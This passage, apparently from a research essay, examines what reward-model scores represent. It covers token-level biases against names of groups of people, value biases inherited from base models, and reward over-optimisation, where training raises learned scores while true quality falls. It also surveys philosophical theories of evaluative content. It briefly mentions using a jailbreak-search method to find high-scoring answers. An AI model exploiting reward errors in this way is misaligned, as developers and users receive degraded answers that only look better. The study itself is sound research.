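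Christian and colleagues think negative sentiment may still lower an answer's score a little, even where the question calls for it. They searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using a method other researchers had developed to find text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. For the smallest Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring three-token answer they found to "greatest thing ever" was "LIFE." with some formatting marks, at 9.4. For "worst thing ever", it was "regret", at 4.6. The gap is weak evidence, though, because training on comparisons doesn't fix how the scores for one prompt compare with the scores for another.

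### Tokens that do well or badly under both prompts

"Best" and "worst" are not simply opposites for a reward model, because many tokens that gain from one prompt do not lose from the other.

| | High under "worst thing ever" | Low under "worst thing ever" |
|---|---|---|
| **High under "best thing ever"** | depends, impossible, subjective, sonder | joy, happiness, love |
| **Low under "best thing ever"** | war, cancer, genocide | code fragments, slurs, names of groups of people |

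"Depends" is an equally evasive answer to both questions, and raters often like cautious answers. Code fragments don't answer either question. "Sonder" is harder to explain, since it is an odd choice for the worst thing ever.

The names of groups of people are the most troubling case. For the smallest Gemma-based model, the tokens with the lowest combined scores include "Jews", "Africans", "Asians", "whites" and "Germans". But these names score very badly even as answers to "What is the worst thing ever?", where they should score well if the model represented these people as bad.

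A better explanation, from Christian and colleagues, is that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that raters reject. "Jews" is a hateful answer to the question about the worst thing, and a rater should reject it. A network that has learned from many such rejections may score the word lower wherever it appears. The researchers also ranked tokens by the probabilities that Gemma's language models give them, and found no similar group of taboo words at the bottom when they combined the two prompts. This suggests that the pattern comes from training on preferences.

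The effect can do harm even if the scores are not a judgment of the people themselves, because a language model trained on such scores may learn not to mention those people. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a similar overreaction, in which the reward models that avoided stereotypes most strongly scored irrelevant responses higher than coherent stereotypical ones.

### A comparison with 1.8 million human choices

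The website EloEverything shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. They had each reward model score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The ten models score on very different scales, so the researchers compared rankings.

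Kendall's τ (tau), the measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between a model and the human ranking, it averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two models, it averaged 0.55. Leaving ties aside, these averages mean that a model and the human ranking put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 65 percent of the time, and two models do so about 78 percent of the time.

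| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" highest, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

Christian and colleagues warn that the site's users are not a representative sample and have no particular incentive to answer truthfully. The users also saw pictures and could ask for more context, while the models had only a few words. Some items had far more comparisons than others, with 3,195 for "Evolution" and 6 for the rapper Mac Miller.

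The difference in the questions may matter even more. The site's users said which of two things they ranked higher, while the models scored a phrase as an answer. A person can rank sex above most things and still think it unsuitable for a chatbot to say. The models were also trained on comparisons made by other people. So a τ of 0.29 doesn't show that the scores are bad predictions of what the models' own raters would choose, although it seems unlikely that any raters would have picked "Sports bra".

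Comparing reward models with people is fairer when both judge the same responses, as they did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The study used responses altered to be, for example, vaguer or heavier on jargon. The reward models chose the vague and jargon-filled versions much more often than people did, with a mismatch of over 50 percent on the study's measure. For responses with more structure, such as lists, the mismatch was about 15 percent.

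### Biases from the underlying language model

The same developer had trained the "LOVE" model and the "freedom" model on the same human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the source of the difference in the underlying language models. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, relationships with others (love, family, friendship). They also wrote 54 versions of the questions about the best and worst things.

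Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did on the positive questions. On the negative questions the pattern reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as candidates for the worst thing. This suggests that each family has its own rough ordering of things from good to bad and applies it to both kinds of question. If Llama-based models simply gave high scores to agency words like "freedom", they would have ranked those words higher on the negative questions too.

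The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to words as language models, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. The team also used a result from reinforcement learning theory that lets the difference between two language models be treated as a reward. If Gemma were trained with some reward until it became Llama, the reward for a word would have to be log q − log p, up to a constant and a scale factor, where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama.

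This formula gives huge rewards to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

If a word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its score is the average probability, 0.3, times the difference in natural logarithms, 0.69, or about 0.21. If the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the difference in logarithms is ten times as large, but the score is practically zero because the average probability is so small. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

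To see whether human comparisons would remove the bias, the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome the gap. That wasn't enough for a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer used a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

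*One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may also give inflated scores to text in the style of its base model, regardless of quality.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Developers also train language models to get higher scores, and this training tends to find answers whose scores are wrong. If a reward model scores a thousand equally good answers and each score is slightly off, the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favour. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which further increases in the learned reward reduce the true reward.

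*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example from training a language model on medical questions, with a reward based on written rubrics instead of a Bradley–Terry score. For about 240 steps, the reward rose together with a separate "gold" score that was not used in training. After that, the reward kept rising to 72 percent, but the gold score fell from its peak of 31.2 percent and was still below it at step 600.

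Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the same pattern in ordinary reward models to a shift in the responses. As training continues, the language model writes responses unlike any in the comparisons the reward model learned from, and the scores become inaccurate. Aouad and colleagues show that when data is the limiting factor, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would increase it by only about 22 percent.

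A reward model can also do well on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using smaller models as judges and a large reference judge to measure the results. One of the smaller judges, which reasoned before giving its verdict, agreed with the reference judge on 83 percent of pairs of human-written stories, up from 60 percent before it was trained as a judge. The story-writing model trained with this judge reached a rating of 803 from the reference judge, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a model trained with the judge's untrained version was rated 542.

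The reference judge was a network trained to predict which stories got more votes on Reddit, and Raychev and colleagues stress that its ratings are not an independent measure of writing quality. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model to stand in for the truth. Experiments like these can show that one prediction of approval has diverged from another, but not that a score still matches approval and no longer matches goodness, or the reverse.

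### Error or a different content

If the scores represent rater approval, the extra points for common words and vague answers are presumably mistakes. One could instead say that the scores correctly represent, say, a mixture of approval, commonness and vagueness. But any new deviation from approval could be added to the mixture in the same way, so the scores could never be wrong, and it is hard to see why we should then call them representations.

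Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of a frog that snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. Either the frog mistakes pellets for flies, or it correctly detects small dark moving things. We can't tell which by observing more snaps, but it may help to know what shaped the response and what would correct it.

We know that training pushes a reward model's scores towards raters' choices, and that nothing in the loss rewards commonness or vagueness for its own sake. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more comparisons, as we would expect if the inherited preferences were errors about approval that the data gradually corrected. It is less clear how to interpret the Qwen gap, which didn't close, or single-word answers, which are probably too rare in the training data for their scores to have been corrected.

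A defender of the approval reading also has to specify whose approval counts. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently match the opinions of some social groups better than those of others. If the defender can choose the group after seeing the scores, almost any pattern will match somebody's approval. The obvious group to choose is the raters who labelled the training data, and visitors to EloEverything and Reddit voters are not substitutes for them.

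The scores' departures from rater approval would support the view that they represent goodness only if they favoured good answers that the raters would have rejected. Most of the departures in these studies favour vagueness, jargon, common words or silence about whole groups of people, and nobody would say that these are merits that the raters missed. If the score represented the reward that a response will earn, over-optimisation would involve no error, because the score is the reward during training against the reward model.

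The difference between Llama and Gemma is the best candidate for a disagreement about what is good. Two people who ranked freedom and love differently would have different values, even if those values came from their upbringing, and the same could be true of models that got theirs from text. But the difference already appears in the word probabilities of the original language models, which measure how likely "Freedom" is to be the next word, whether or not freedom is better than love. A person who puts freedom first can also usually be swayed by reasons, such as the thought of a free but lonely old age. In these experiments, the rankings changed in response to more comparisons, which give the raters' choices without their reasons.

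## What the scores are used for: evaluation, command or forecast

Suppose two route planners use the same network to predict how long a drive will take. One picks the quickest route. The other picks the slowest, because it belongs to a driving instructor whose pupils need practice in heavy traffic. If the network predicts 40 minutes for the ring road, longer than for any other route, the first planner avoids the road and the instructor's planner chooses it. The prediction is accurate in both planners if the drive takes 40 minutes. So if either planner represents the ring road as good or bad, that must be because of how the planner uses the prediction.

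### Content that depends on use

Many theories hold that use helps to determine what a representation is about. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke over an empty forest doesn't represent anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that philosophers commonly also require that some system use the information, and that this use result from a history of selection or learning. This history makes error possible. Natural selection favoured animals with brain cells that detect edges in what they see, so detecting edges is the cells' function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

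Theories that rely on such histories are called *teleosemantic*. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) explains one version in terms of a sender and a receiver. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive. They can't see the danger, but diving after a slap works better than diving at random because slaps usually go with danger. On this theory, the slap therefore represents danger. It also has a directive content, "dive", because selection has shaped the other beavers to dive when they hear it. Pain and Mann allow reinforcement learning and deliberate design to take the place of natural selection, so the theory can apply to software.

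AlphaGo's designers kept its value network because the outputs helped the program choose good moves. They did so because high outputs were correlated with positions that led to wins. The theory therefore gives a high output the descriptive content "likely to win", and perhaps the directive content "head for this position". Neither is obviously the same as "this is good".

Reward models are selected in two ways. Training adjusts their weights to match raters' choices, which favours the content "raters would prefer this". Developers also choose between finished reward models, and may do so by the effects of using them. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that were about equally accurate, and found that one made a language model much worse while the other improved it. A developer who kept the better one would be selecting it for its effects on answers. If she measured those effects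 by whether patients came to harm, for example, the theory would give some reason to treat the score as representing quality. If she measured them by asking more raters, the theory would again favour treating it as representing approval.

Philosophers disagree about how far human feedback can connect a model to anything beyond people's opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models trained with it are especially likely to have internal states that represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that such training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and labels. The answer may depend on how the raters work. For example, their labels will depend on whether two medicines interact if they look it up, but only on what sounds right if they go by tone.

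### Functions and goals

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could turn behaviour into action. For example, a bird that pecks at pellets may find that the red ones taste good. Learning then connects pecking to a state of the bird's visual system, because that state already occurs when it sees red pellets. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets and the bird's pecking is an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this account would make AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, an agent. Training connects AlexNet's internal patterns for pandas to the label "panda" in much the same way, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

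Butlin solves this by adding a condition about what the learning is sensitive to. A system that learns a video game by reinforcement has to find out, without being told the correct moves, which moves lead to situations where it can score later, so it comes to make moves because of what they lead to. AlexNet gets the correct label for every picture, and its answers have no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin concludes that the game-playing system has a goal, whereas AlexNet only has a function, as a heart does.

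Butlin doesn't discuss reward models, but the standard kind resembles AlexNet in that the data specify the preferred response in each pair and the model's scores don't affect which pair comes next. By his criterion, its function is to predict choices and it has no goal, so it isn't trying to bring about better answers. Reward models that write critiques are a harder case, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning and each word of a critique affects what the model writes next. They may well count as having a goal, but it would be to reach the verdict that earns the reward, usually the one that matches the human label.

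### What an error signal is about

One quantity in reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error, has been the subject of a detailed argument about what it represents. The error is the gap between the reward that an animal expected and the reward it got, and certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave like it. When monkeys get an unexpected squirt of juice, these neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys have learned that a light or sound comes before the juice, the neurons respond to the light or sound and no longer to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual level.

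Nicholas Shea argued in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that this signal represents something about the content of another representation, the animal's estimate of reward, and not just about its physical form. In his view, the signal has the indicative content that the estimate differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and the imperative content that the estimate should go up or down in proportion.

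On Shea's account, the error of 0.4 in the earlier worked example has roughly the content "that estimate was 0.4 too low, so raise it". This is a kind of criticism of the estimate, and it doesn't represent the situation as good. For example, a driver who expects a fine of £100 and gets one of £40 has a positive error of 60, but the fine is still bad for him.

Pain and Mann consider an objection that also applies to value functions. If error signals are what make the estimates accurate, the estimates seem to depend on the errors, but an error can't be about an estimate that has no content yet. They reply that what gives a representation its content can differ from what keeps it accurate. For a value function, this means the error signal can't be the source of any evaluative content. If the estimate is only a forecast of reward, the error corrects that forecast.

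In many systems, however, the same error also changes the policy. When an answer turns out better than a critic predicted, the error raises the critic's estimate and makes the language model more likely to write the same thing again. This second effect looks more like a command to produce more of the same than a correction.

### "This is good" or "more of this"

Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain involve commands. The pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling is its *valence*. *Evaluativists* think valence represents something as good or bad, so the pleasure of eating an apple has a content like "this is good". *Imperativists* think the content is a command like "more of this", which can be obeyed or disobeyed but, unlike an evaluation, can't be correct or incorrect.

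Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends evaluativism with an argument from use. Things that feel good, such as eating when hungry, have generally helped animals to survive and reproduce, so pleasure carries information about *adaptive value*. Decision-making and learning rely on pleasure because it carries this information. On the leading theories of content, pleasure therefore represents adaptive value. Carruthers thinks that imperativists have to accept this much, and that once they do, commands have nothing left to explain. He adds that people can't help staring at a gruesome accident. If the unpleasantness were a command to have less of the experience, they ought to look away. (This counts only against imperativists who think the command is about the experience and not about the accident.)

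Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, reply with two rules of thumb. A state probably has imperative content if it carries more information about what the creature will do than about the world, and if it comes late in the process that leads from the senses to behaviour. In one of their examples, a cool surface feels pleasant to somebody who is overheated and unpleasant to somebody who is chilled. The pleasantness alone therefore carries almost no information about how cool the surface is, but it is a good guide to whether the person will keep touching it.

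Carruthers could answer that the pleasantness carries information about whether the temperature suits the body. Martínez and Barlassina object that this is a combination of properties, "cold outside and hot inside, or hot outside and cold inside", and they don't think minds represent arbitrary combinations like that. This objection seems weak, because both halves of the combination bring the body closer to its setpoint, in Juechems and Summerfield's sense, and any animal has reason to track that single property.

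Martínez and Barlassina are more convincing when they warn against relying on the word "value" in scientific models. A model of choice might measure a thirsty person's preferences as +10 for water and −1 for an apple, and correctly predict that she takes the water. The prediction is the same whether +10 represents how good the water is or the strength of an internal command to drink it.

Carruthers's argument doesn't show that AlphaGo's value network represents adaptive value, because survival and reproduction played no part in the program's history. The information that explains the network's use is about winning. Carruthers could say that winning is to AlphaGo what adaptive value is to an animal. But adaptive value is itself descriptive, since it consists in surviving and leaving offspring. On his account, a woman on the pill who enjoys sex seems to be representing adaptive value that may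 not be there, yet few people would tell her she was mistaken in finding it good. Carruthers says that valence doesn't represent goodness "as such", meaning that it involves no concept of goodness. If adaptive value counts as a kind of goodness only because of what pleasure does in an animal's decisions, we should ask whether anything plays the same role in a machine.

Deep Q-networks, AlphaGo's value network and the critics used in language-model training all estimate return, but their outputs are classified differently under the rules of thumb that Martínez and Barlassina propose. Apart from occasional random moves, a deep Q-network takes the action with the highest output, so its outputs come last and together determine what it does. This makes them look like commands, but only partly, because each is also an estimate that can be accurate or inaccurate. Ruth Millikan calls a representation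 that both describes and directs a "pushmi-pullyu". AlphaGo combines the value of a position with the results of many others before it moves, so a single value indicates more about how the game will end than about the next move. The critic's outputs are forecasts by these rules, since they are even further removed from behaviour and the language model doesn't use them when it writes.

### Butlin's conditions

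In his talk on valenced experience, Butlin avoids choosing between evaluativism and imperativism. He thinks both sides can agree on what a valenced state has to do. It has to motivate an action that implies a stance, either at once or by changing what the system does in future. It also has to pick out the thing the stance is towards, which may be present or only imagined. Finally, it should feed into further thinking rather than cause the action directly, though Butlin puts a question mark against this condition.

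These are conditions for experiences that feel good or bad, so Butlin also requires the state to be conscious. Evaluation alone doesn't seem to need consciousness. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers gives the example of gut signals about sugar and fat, which affect the brain's reward system without our noticing. Carruthers also describes a proofreader who reads the word "island" and suddenly finds himself daydreaming about the Caribbean. The word unconsciously activates a memory of a holiday, and the memory's positive valence then draws his attention to it. If this is right, the memory had its valence before it became conscious.

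*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that learning needs a signal with a direction, up or down, and that the signal's sign and its feeling are the same property. If so, training today's AI systems already produces experience on a large scale. But we can calculate the error of 0.4 on paper, including its sign, and presumably the calculation involves no good feeling. Berg could reply that a written calculation isn't learning. A spreadsheet that stores the new estimate is learning, at least in the engineer's sense, and showing that it feels anything would take a separate argument.

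Another objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because only living things that maintain themselves have interests. Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences connected to events outside themselves, such as reproduction. He assumes that conscious experience depends on internal processes, and a machine could copy the processes behind those experiences.

The reward in ordinary training doesn't meet the conditions, because it arrives too late to affect the network's assessment of its input. Butlin quotes the slogan "Models don't see reward", though his argument depends on the assumption that the experience would have to occur while the network was processing the input.

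The slogan isn't true of every model. In *algorithm distillation*, developed by Laskin and colleagues, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) reads a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards. It can connect a reward with what came before it and act differently next time without any change to its weights. Butlin concludes that a reward could cause a valenced experience in such a system. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 argument that a network trained only to imitate a reinforcement learner isn't an agent, because the transformer was trained to imitate records of other systems learning. He could say that it becomes an agent as it learns from its own rewards. Otherwise it would be taking a stance for or against things without having any goals.

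AlphaGo's value network does well on all three conditions, since each output is about a particular future position, affects which moves AlphaGo makes and feeds into a search. Butlin's verdict on a deep Q-network is less favourable because its outputs come at the end of the process. That verdict depends on the condition marked with a question mark, that outputs feed into further processing. Suppose an engineer takes a finished deep Q-network and adds a program that looks several moves ahead, using the network's outputs to assess each line of play. The outputs are the same numbers as before, but they now feed into further processing. A theory on which use determines content can accept that they have become evaluations, though it is odd that this could happen without any change to the network.

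### Applying the conditions to a reward model

A reward model only produces a score, and the program around it determines how the score is used. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In training, the program uses them to change a language model's weights. In *best-of-n sampling*, which changes no weights, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program sends the user the highest-scoring one.

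In both cases the score picks out a response, because the program stores the two together. It is less clear that the score motivates a stance. Butlin's examples of stances include learning to repeat an action or to refrain from it, and training does make the language model more or less likely to repeat a response. But the language model does the learning, not the reward model that produces the score. The score alone also doesn't determine whether the response becomes more or less probable. In group relative policy optimisation, a response that scores 2.0 becomes more probable if its group's average is 1.0 and less probable if the average is 3.0. An imperativist should therefore look for the command in the difference between the score and the average.

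In best-of-n sampling, a program uses the scores to choose between possible responses before the user sees any of them, which is closer to what AlphaGo does. Usually the program picks the response with the highest score, so the scores come at the end of the processing, like a deep Q-network's outputs. Some programs instead score half-finished answers and use the scores to decide which ones to continue, so those scores feed into further processing. The same reward model could be used in all these ways and give the same text the same score each time.

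### Whose evaluation?

If a high score is an evaluation, it ought to be somebody's, but it doesn't seem to be the reward model's, even though the reward model computed it. An examiner may mark a thousand scripts without admitting anyone to a university, and her marks are still her evaluations, so the fact that a reward model never acts on its scores isn't enough to rule it out. But the examiner also recommends good essays to friends, rewrites bad paragraphs of her own, and changes a mark if a colleague shows her that she missed the point. A standard reward model does nothing comparable, and no part of it uses the score. Even if the network contains the information that war is bad, it only uses that information to predict how well "war" will score as an answer, which doesn't make it for or against anything.

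The evaluation could belong instead to the language model in training. When a dog gets a biscuit for sitting, the biscuit expresses the trainer's approval, but the dog also enjoys it. In ordinary training, a language model has nothing corresponding to that enjoyment, because it never receives the score as input. Training may leave the model with evaluations of its own, but those would be separate from the score, and researchers would have to look for them inside the model. If a developer puts the score into the prompt and asks for a better attempt, the model can respond to the score, as Laskin's transformer responds to past rewards. Even then, it might treat a low score only as information about what somebody else thinks.

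There is a better case for saying that the developer evaluates the responses. She chose the raters, wrote their guidelines and decided to train towards high scores. She could have used the same reward model to train towards low scores, as a team might do to generate harmful answers for testing a safety filter. But she hasn't read most of the responses. Her position is like that of a manager who gives job applicants three points for a degree and one for each year of experience. If this system rejects Ahmed, the manager is answerable for it, even though she has never heard of him and might be appalled by the result. She has judged only that people with more points are better candidates. Likewise, the developer has judged that high-scoring responses are worth encouraging in general, without judging each response.

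Perhaps, then, nobody has evaluated the response. If a political party adopts whatever policy a pollster predicts will be popular, neither the party nor the pollster needs to think the policy is good. Voters who hear about it will judge it later. Similarly, a reward model's score is based on raters' judgments of other responses, and it predicts how a rater would judge this one, even if no rater ever does. This account fits the usual training method well, and it explains why the score can push a language model towards an answer that everyone involved would reject if they read it.

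The opinion-poll comparison overlooks the possibility that a score is an evaluation by a larger system that contains the reward model. AlphaGo's value network is only one part of the program that plays Go, and if the value of a position is an evaluation, it is AlphaGo's, just as the pleasure of eating an apple belongs to the person and not to the part of the brain that registers it. During training, the larger system would consist of the language model, the reward model and the program that updates the weights. The score is produced inside this system and is used to train it to repeat some responses and avoid others. Butlin's assumption that everything must happen while one network processes an input is reasonable for experience but harder to justify for evaluation alone. However, this system stops existing when training ends. The chatbot that people talk to usually contains no reward model,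 so it can't have inherited the evaluation along with the habits.

A chatbot that uses best-of-n sampling does keep its reward model, and when it sends one response and discards fifteen, we can naturally say it prefers the one it sends. But it consists of two networks and a few lines of code that pick the highest-scoring response, and that code has learned nothing from the consequences of its choices. On Butlin's 2022 view, this makes it doubtful that the choice is an action. Even if the chatbot counts as an agent, its scores are still forecasts of what raters would prefer. On the attitude view, choosing a response because of such a forecast might be enough to count as treating it as good. On the content view, the chatbot would also have to represent the response as good, which it doesn't need to do to pick whatever will be popular.

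## Whether a single number can say that something is good

A standard reward model learns only which responses are better than others, not whether any of them are good. If a chatbot writes sixteen responses and sends the one with the highest score, it may be sending the least bad of sixteen bad answers, and you couldn't tell this from the scores.

### Better without good

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so an engineer can add any amount c to the score of every response to a prompt without changing the predictions or the loss:

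(rᵢ + c) − (rⱼ + c) = rᵢ − rⱼ

She can choose a different c for each prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

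Reward models differ widely in their average scores. Christian and colleagues had models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever. The average was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. Each model's scores stay close to its average, so nearly all of the first model's scores are negative and nearly all of the second's are positive. If zero separated good answers from bad ones, the second model would count almost every token as a good answer. Even two versions of one model, with the same developer and underlying language model, averaged −30.4 and −9.3.

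Engineers can pick a zero by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the items' scores to add up to zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a similar technique, which subtracts a running average. A positive score then means "better than average", which some answers will be even if all of them are terrible.

The scores could have evaluative content even without a natural zero. The zero of the Celsius scale is also a convention, and thermometers still represent temperature. A score could represent one answer as better than another without representing either as good. But people also need to know whether the best option is good enough. For example, a doctor who ranks three treatments correctly may still recommend none of them.

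### Moving the zero of a value function

Estimates of return have a similar freedom. Suppose a task never ends, the discount is 0.9, and an engineer adds 1 to every reward. Every value then rises by

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

On the textbook grid with the random walker, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of cell A from 8.8 to 18.8 and that of the worst corner from −2.0 to 8.0, so every cell has a positive value. Subtracting 1 instead lowers even cell A to −1.2, so every cell has a negative value. A system that picks the action with the highest value would make the same choices in all three versions, because the values of all its options shift by the same amount.

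Engineers can also move the value of each state by a different amount without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call this *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If states nearer a door have higher potentials, a robot gains reward by moving towards the door and loses it by moving away. Without the loss, it could collect reward for ever by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that aren't based on potentials in this way.

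Over a whole run, the potentials of the states along the way cancel out, leaving only the potential of the starting state. As Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the result, the new optimal value of a state is its old optimal value minus its potential:

new v\*(s) = v\*(s) − Φ(s)

The designer may choose any potential, including v\*, and choosing v\* gives every state an optimal value of zero. The walkers receive −1 per step until they reach an exit, with no discount, so the optimal value five steps from the exit is −5. With v\* as the potential, a step from there towards the exit earns −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0, and a step away earns −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. The best policy is still to walk to the exit, but it now earns a total of 0 whether the walker starts one step away or a thousand. All the guidance is in the rewards for single steps,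 which equal the optimal advantages that Knox's raters may have been judging.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the ordinary rewards but adds the potentials to its initial action-value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. If a room has a potential of 50, the second learner's estimates for actions in that room are always 50 higher than the first's. The second learner's estimates could therefore be positive while the first's are negative, even though both enter and leave the room on the same occasions.

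If use determines content, this case is a reason not to read a positive estimate as "good" or a negative one as "bad". The case poses no difficulty if the estimates are read as forecasts, because the two learners receive different rewards and each learner's estimates can be accurate about its own rewards.

### A working zero

A defender of the evaluative reading can reply that the position of zero matters once a system can end the task. Suppose a system in a maze receives −1 per step until it leaves. Its best policy is to leave as soon as possible. If an engineer adds 2 to the reward for each step, the system earns 1 per step and does best by never leaving. If stopping earns nothing, the system should continue when the value of continuing is positive and stop when it is negative. Butlin gives continuing or stopping as one example of taking a stance for or against something.

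*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives this reply some mathematical support. It starts from preferences between *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and gives the empty history a value of 0. If a reward function matches those preferences, multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number preserves the match, but adding a constant to them doesn't. A positive constant, for example, would make long histories more attractive compared with short ones.

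This working zero exists, but it marks the point where carrying on is exactly as good as stopping, and stopping may itself be good or bad. A patient may prefer a painful treatment to dying without it and still think the treatment bad. A chess program that can resign receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing or resigning. If it has a one in ten chance of winning and no chance of a draw, its position has a value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This is above its break-even point of −1, so it should play on even though the value is negative.

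Perhaps "good" always means "better than some neutral alternative", in which case the defender needs a reason to treat stopping as neutral. Shaping can also move the value of stopping away from zero. Suppose carrying on from a certain state is worth 3 and stopping is worth 0. If the designer gives that state a potential of 3 and the end of the task a potential of 0, carrying on is worth 0 and stopping is worth −3, so the system still carries on even though the value of doing so is no longer positive.

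The reply doesn't help with how language models are usually trained. Each response gets one score when it is complete, so adding 5 to every score adds 5 to every return. Group relative policy optimisation then subtracts the group's average, which removes the 5.

### Reward models with a threshold

Some researchers have tried to give reward models a meaningful zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject every response they see. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater would choose it over rejecting everything:

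R(response) = log P(choose it) − log P(reject all)

Suppose 50 percent of raters choose the first of two answers, 20 percent choose the second and 30 percent reject both. The first answer gets a score of log(50/30), or about 0.51, and the second gets log(20/30), or about −0.41. Adding a constant to both scores would make the predictions wrong, because the score for rejection is fixed at 0.

The zero depends on collecting the data properly. Rho and Lee warn against dropping rejections to balance the data. If an engineer cuts the share of rejections from a half to a quarter, every score rises by log 3, or about 1.1. The second answer then goes from −0.41 to 0.69 and counts as acceptable, although the raters haven't changed their minds.

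A threshold lets a chatbot withhold all its responses and pass the question to a person. Rho and Lee found that with ordinary best-of-n sampling, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. Their method reduced such failures by 70 percent when set to be cautious.

The raters' judgments still determine where zero falls. If 70 percent of them would accept the wrong answer about the medicines and 30 percent would reject it, its score is about 0.85, which is above the threshold of zero. Rho and Lee also allow the standard to vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. That seems right, since whether an answer is good also depends on what was asked for. But it means equal scores on two prompts don't indicate equal quality.

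*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model partly on evaluative words. The model gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. Annotators label some responses "good", "normal" or "bad", and training moves the probability into the matching part of the scale. A rating learned this way is closer to a copied judgment than a Bradley–Terry score is, although raters who were fooled by the wrong answer would presumably have labelled it "good". Adding the labels changed the average benchmark result by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. We should expect a small effect if the benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick the better response, since that doesn't require representing whether either is good.

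### Kindness, accuracy and safety

Even with a fixed zero, a single number has to summarize everything that matters about a response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this "scalar collapse" and suggests separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A program that has to choose one response still needs some way to combine those scores.

The obvious way is a weighted sum, which can't express some simple preferences. Suppose three replies to a worried patient have these ratings:

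| Reply | Accuracy | Kindness | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
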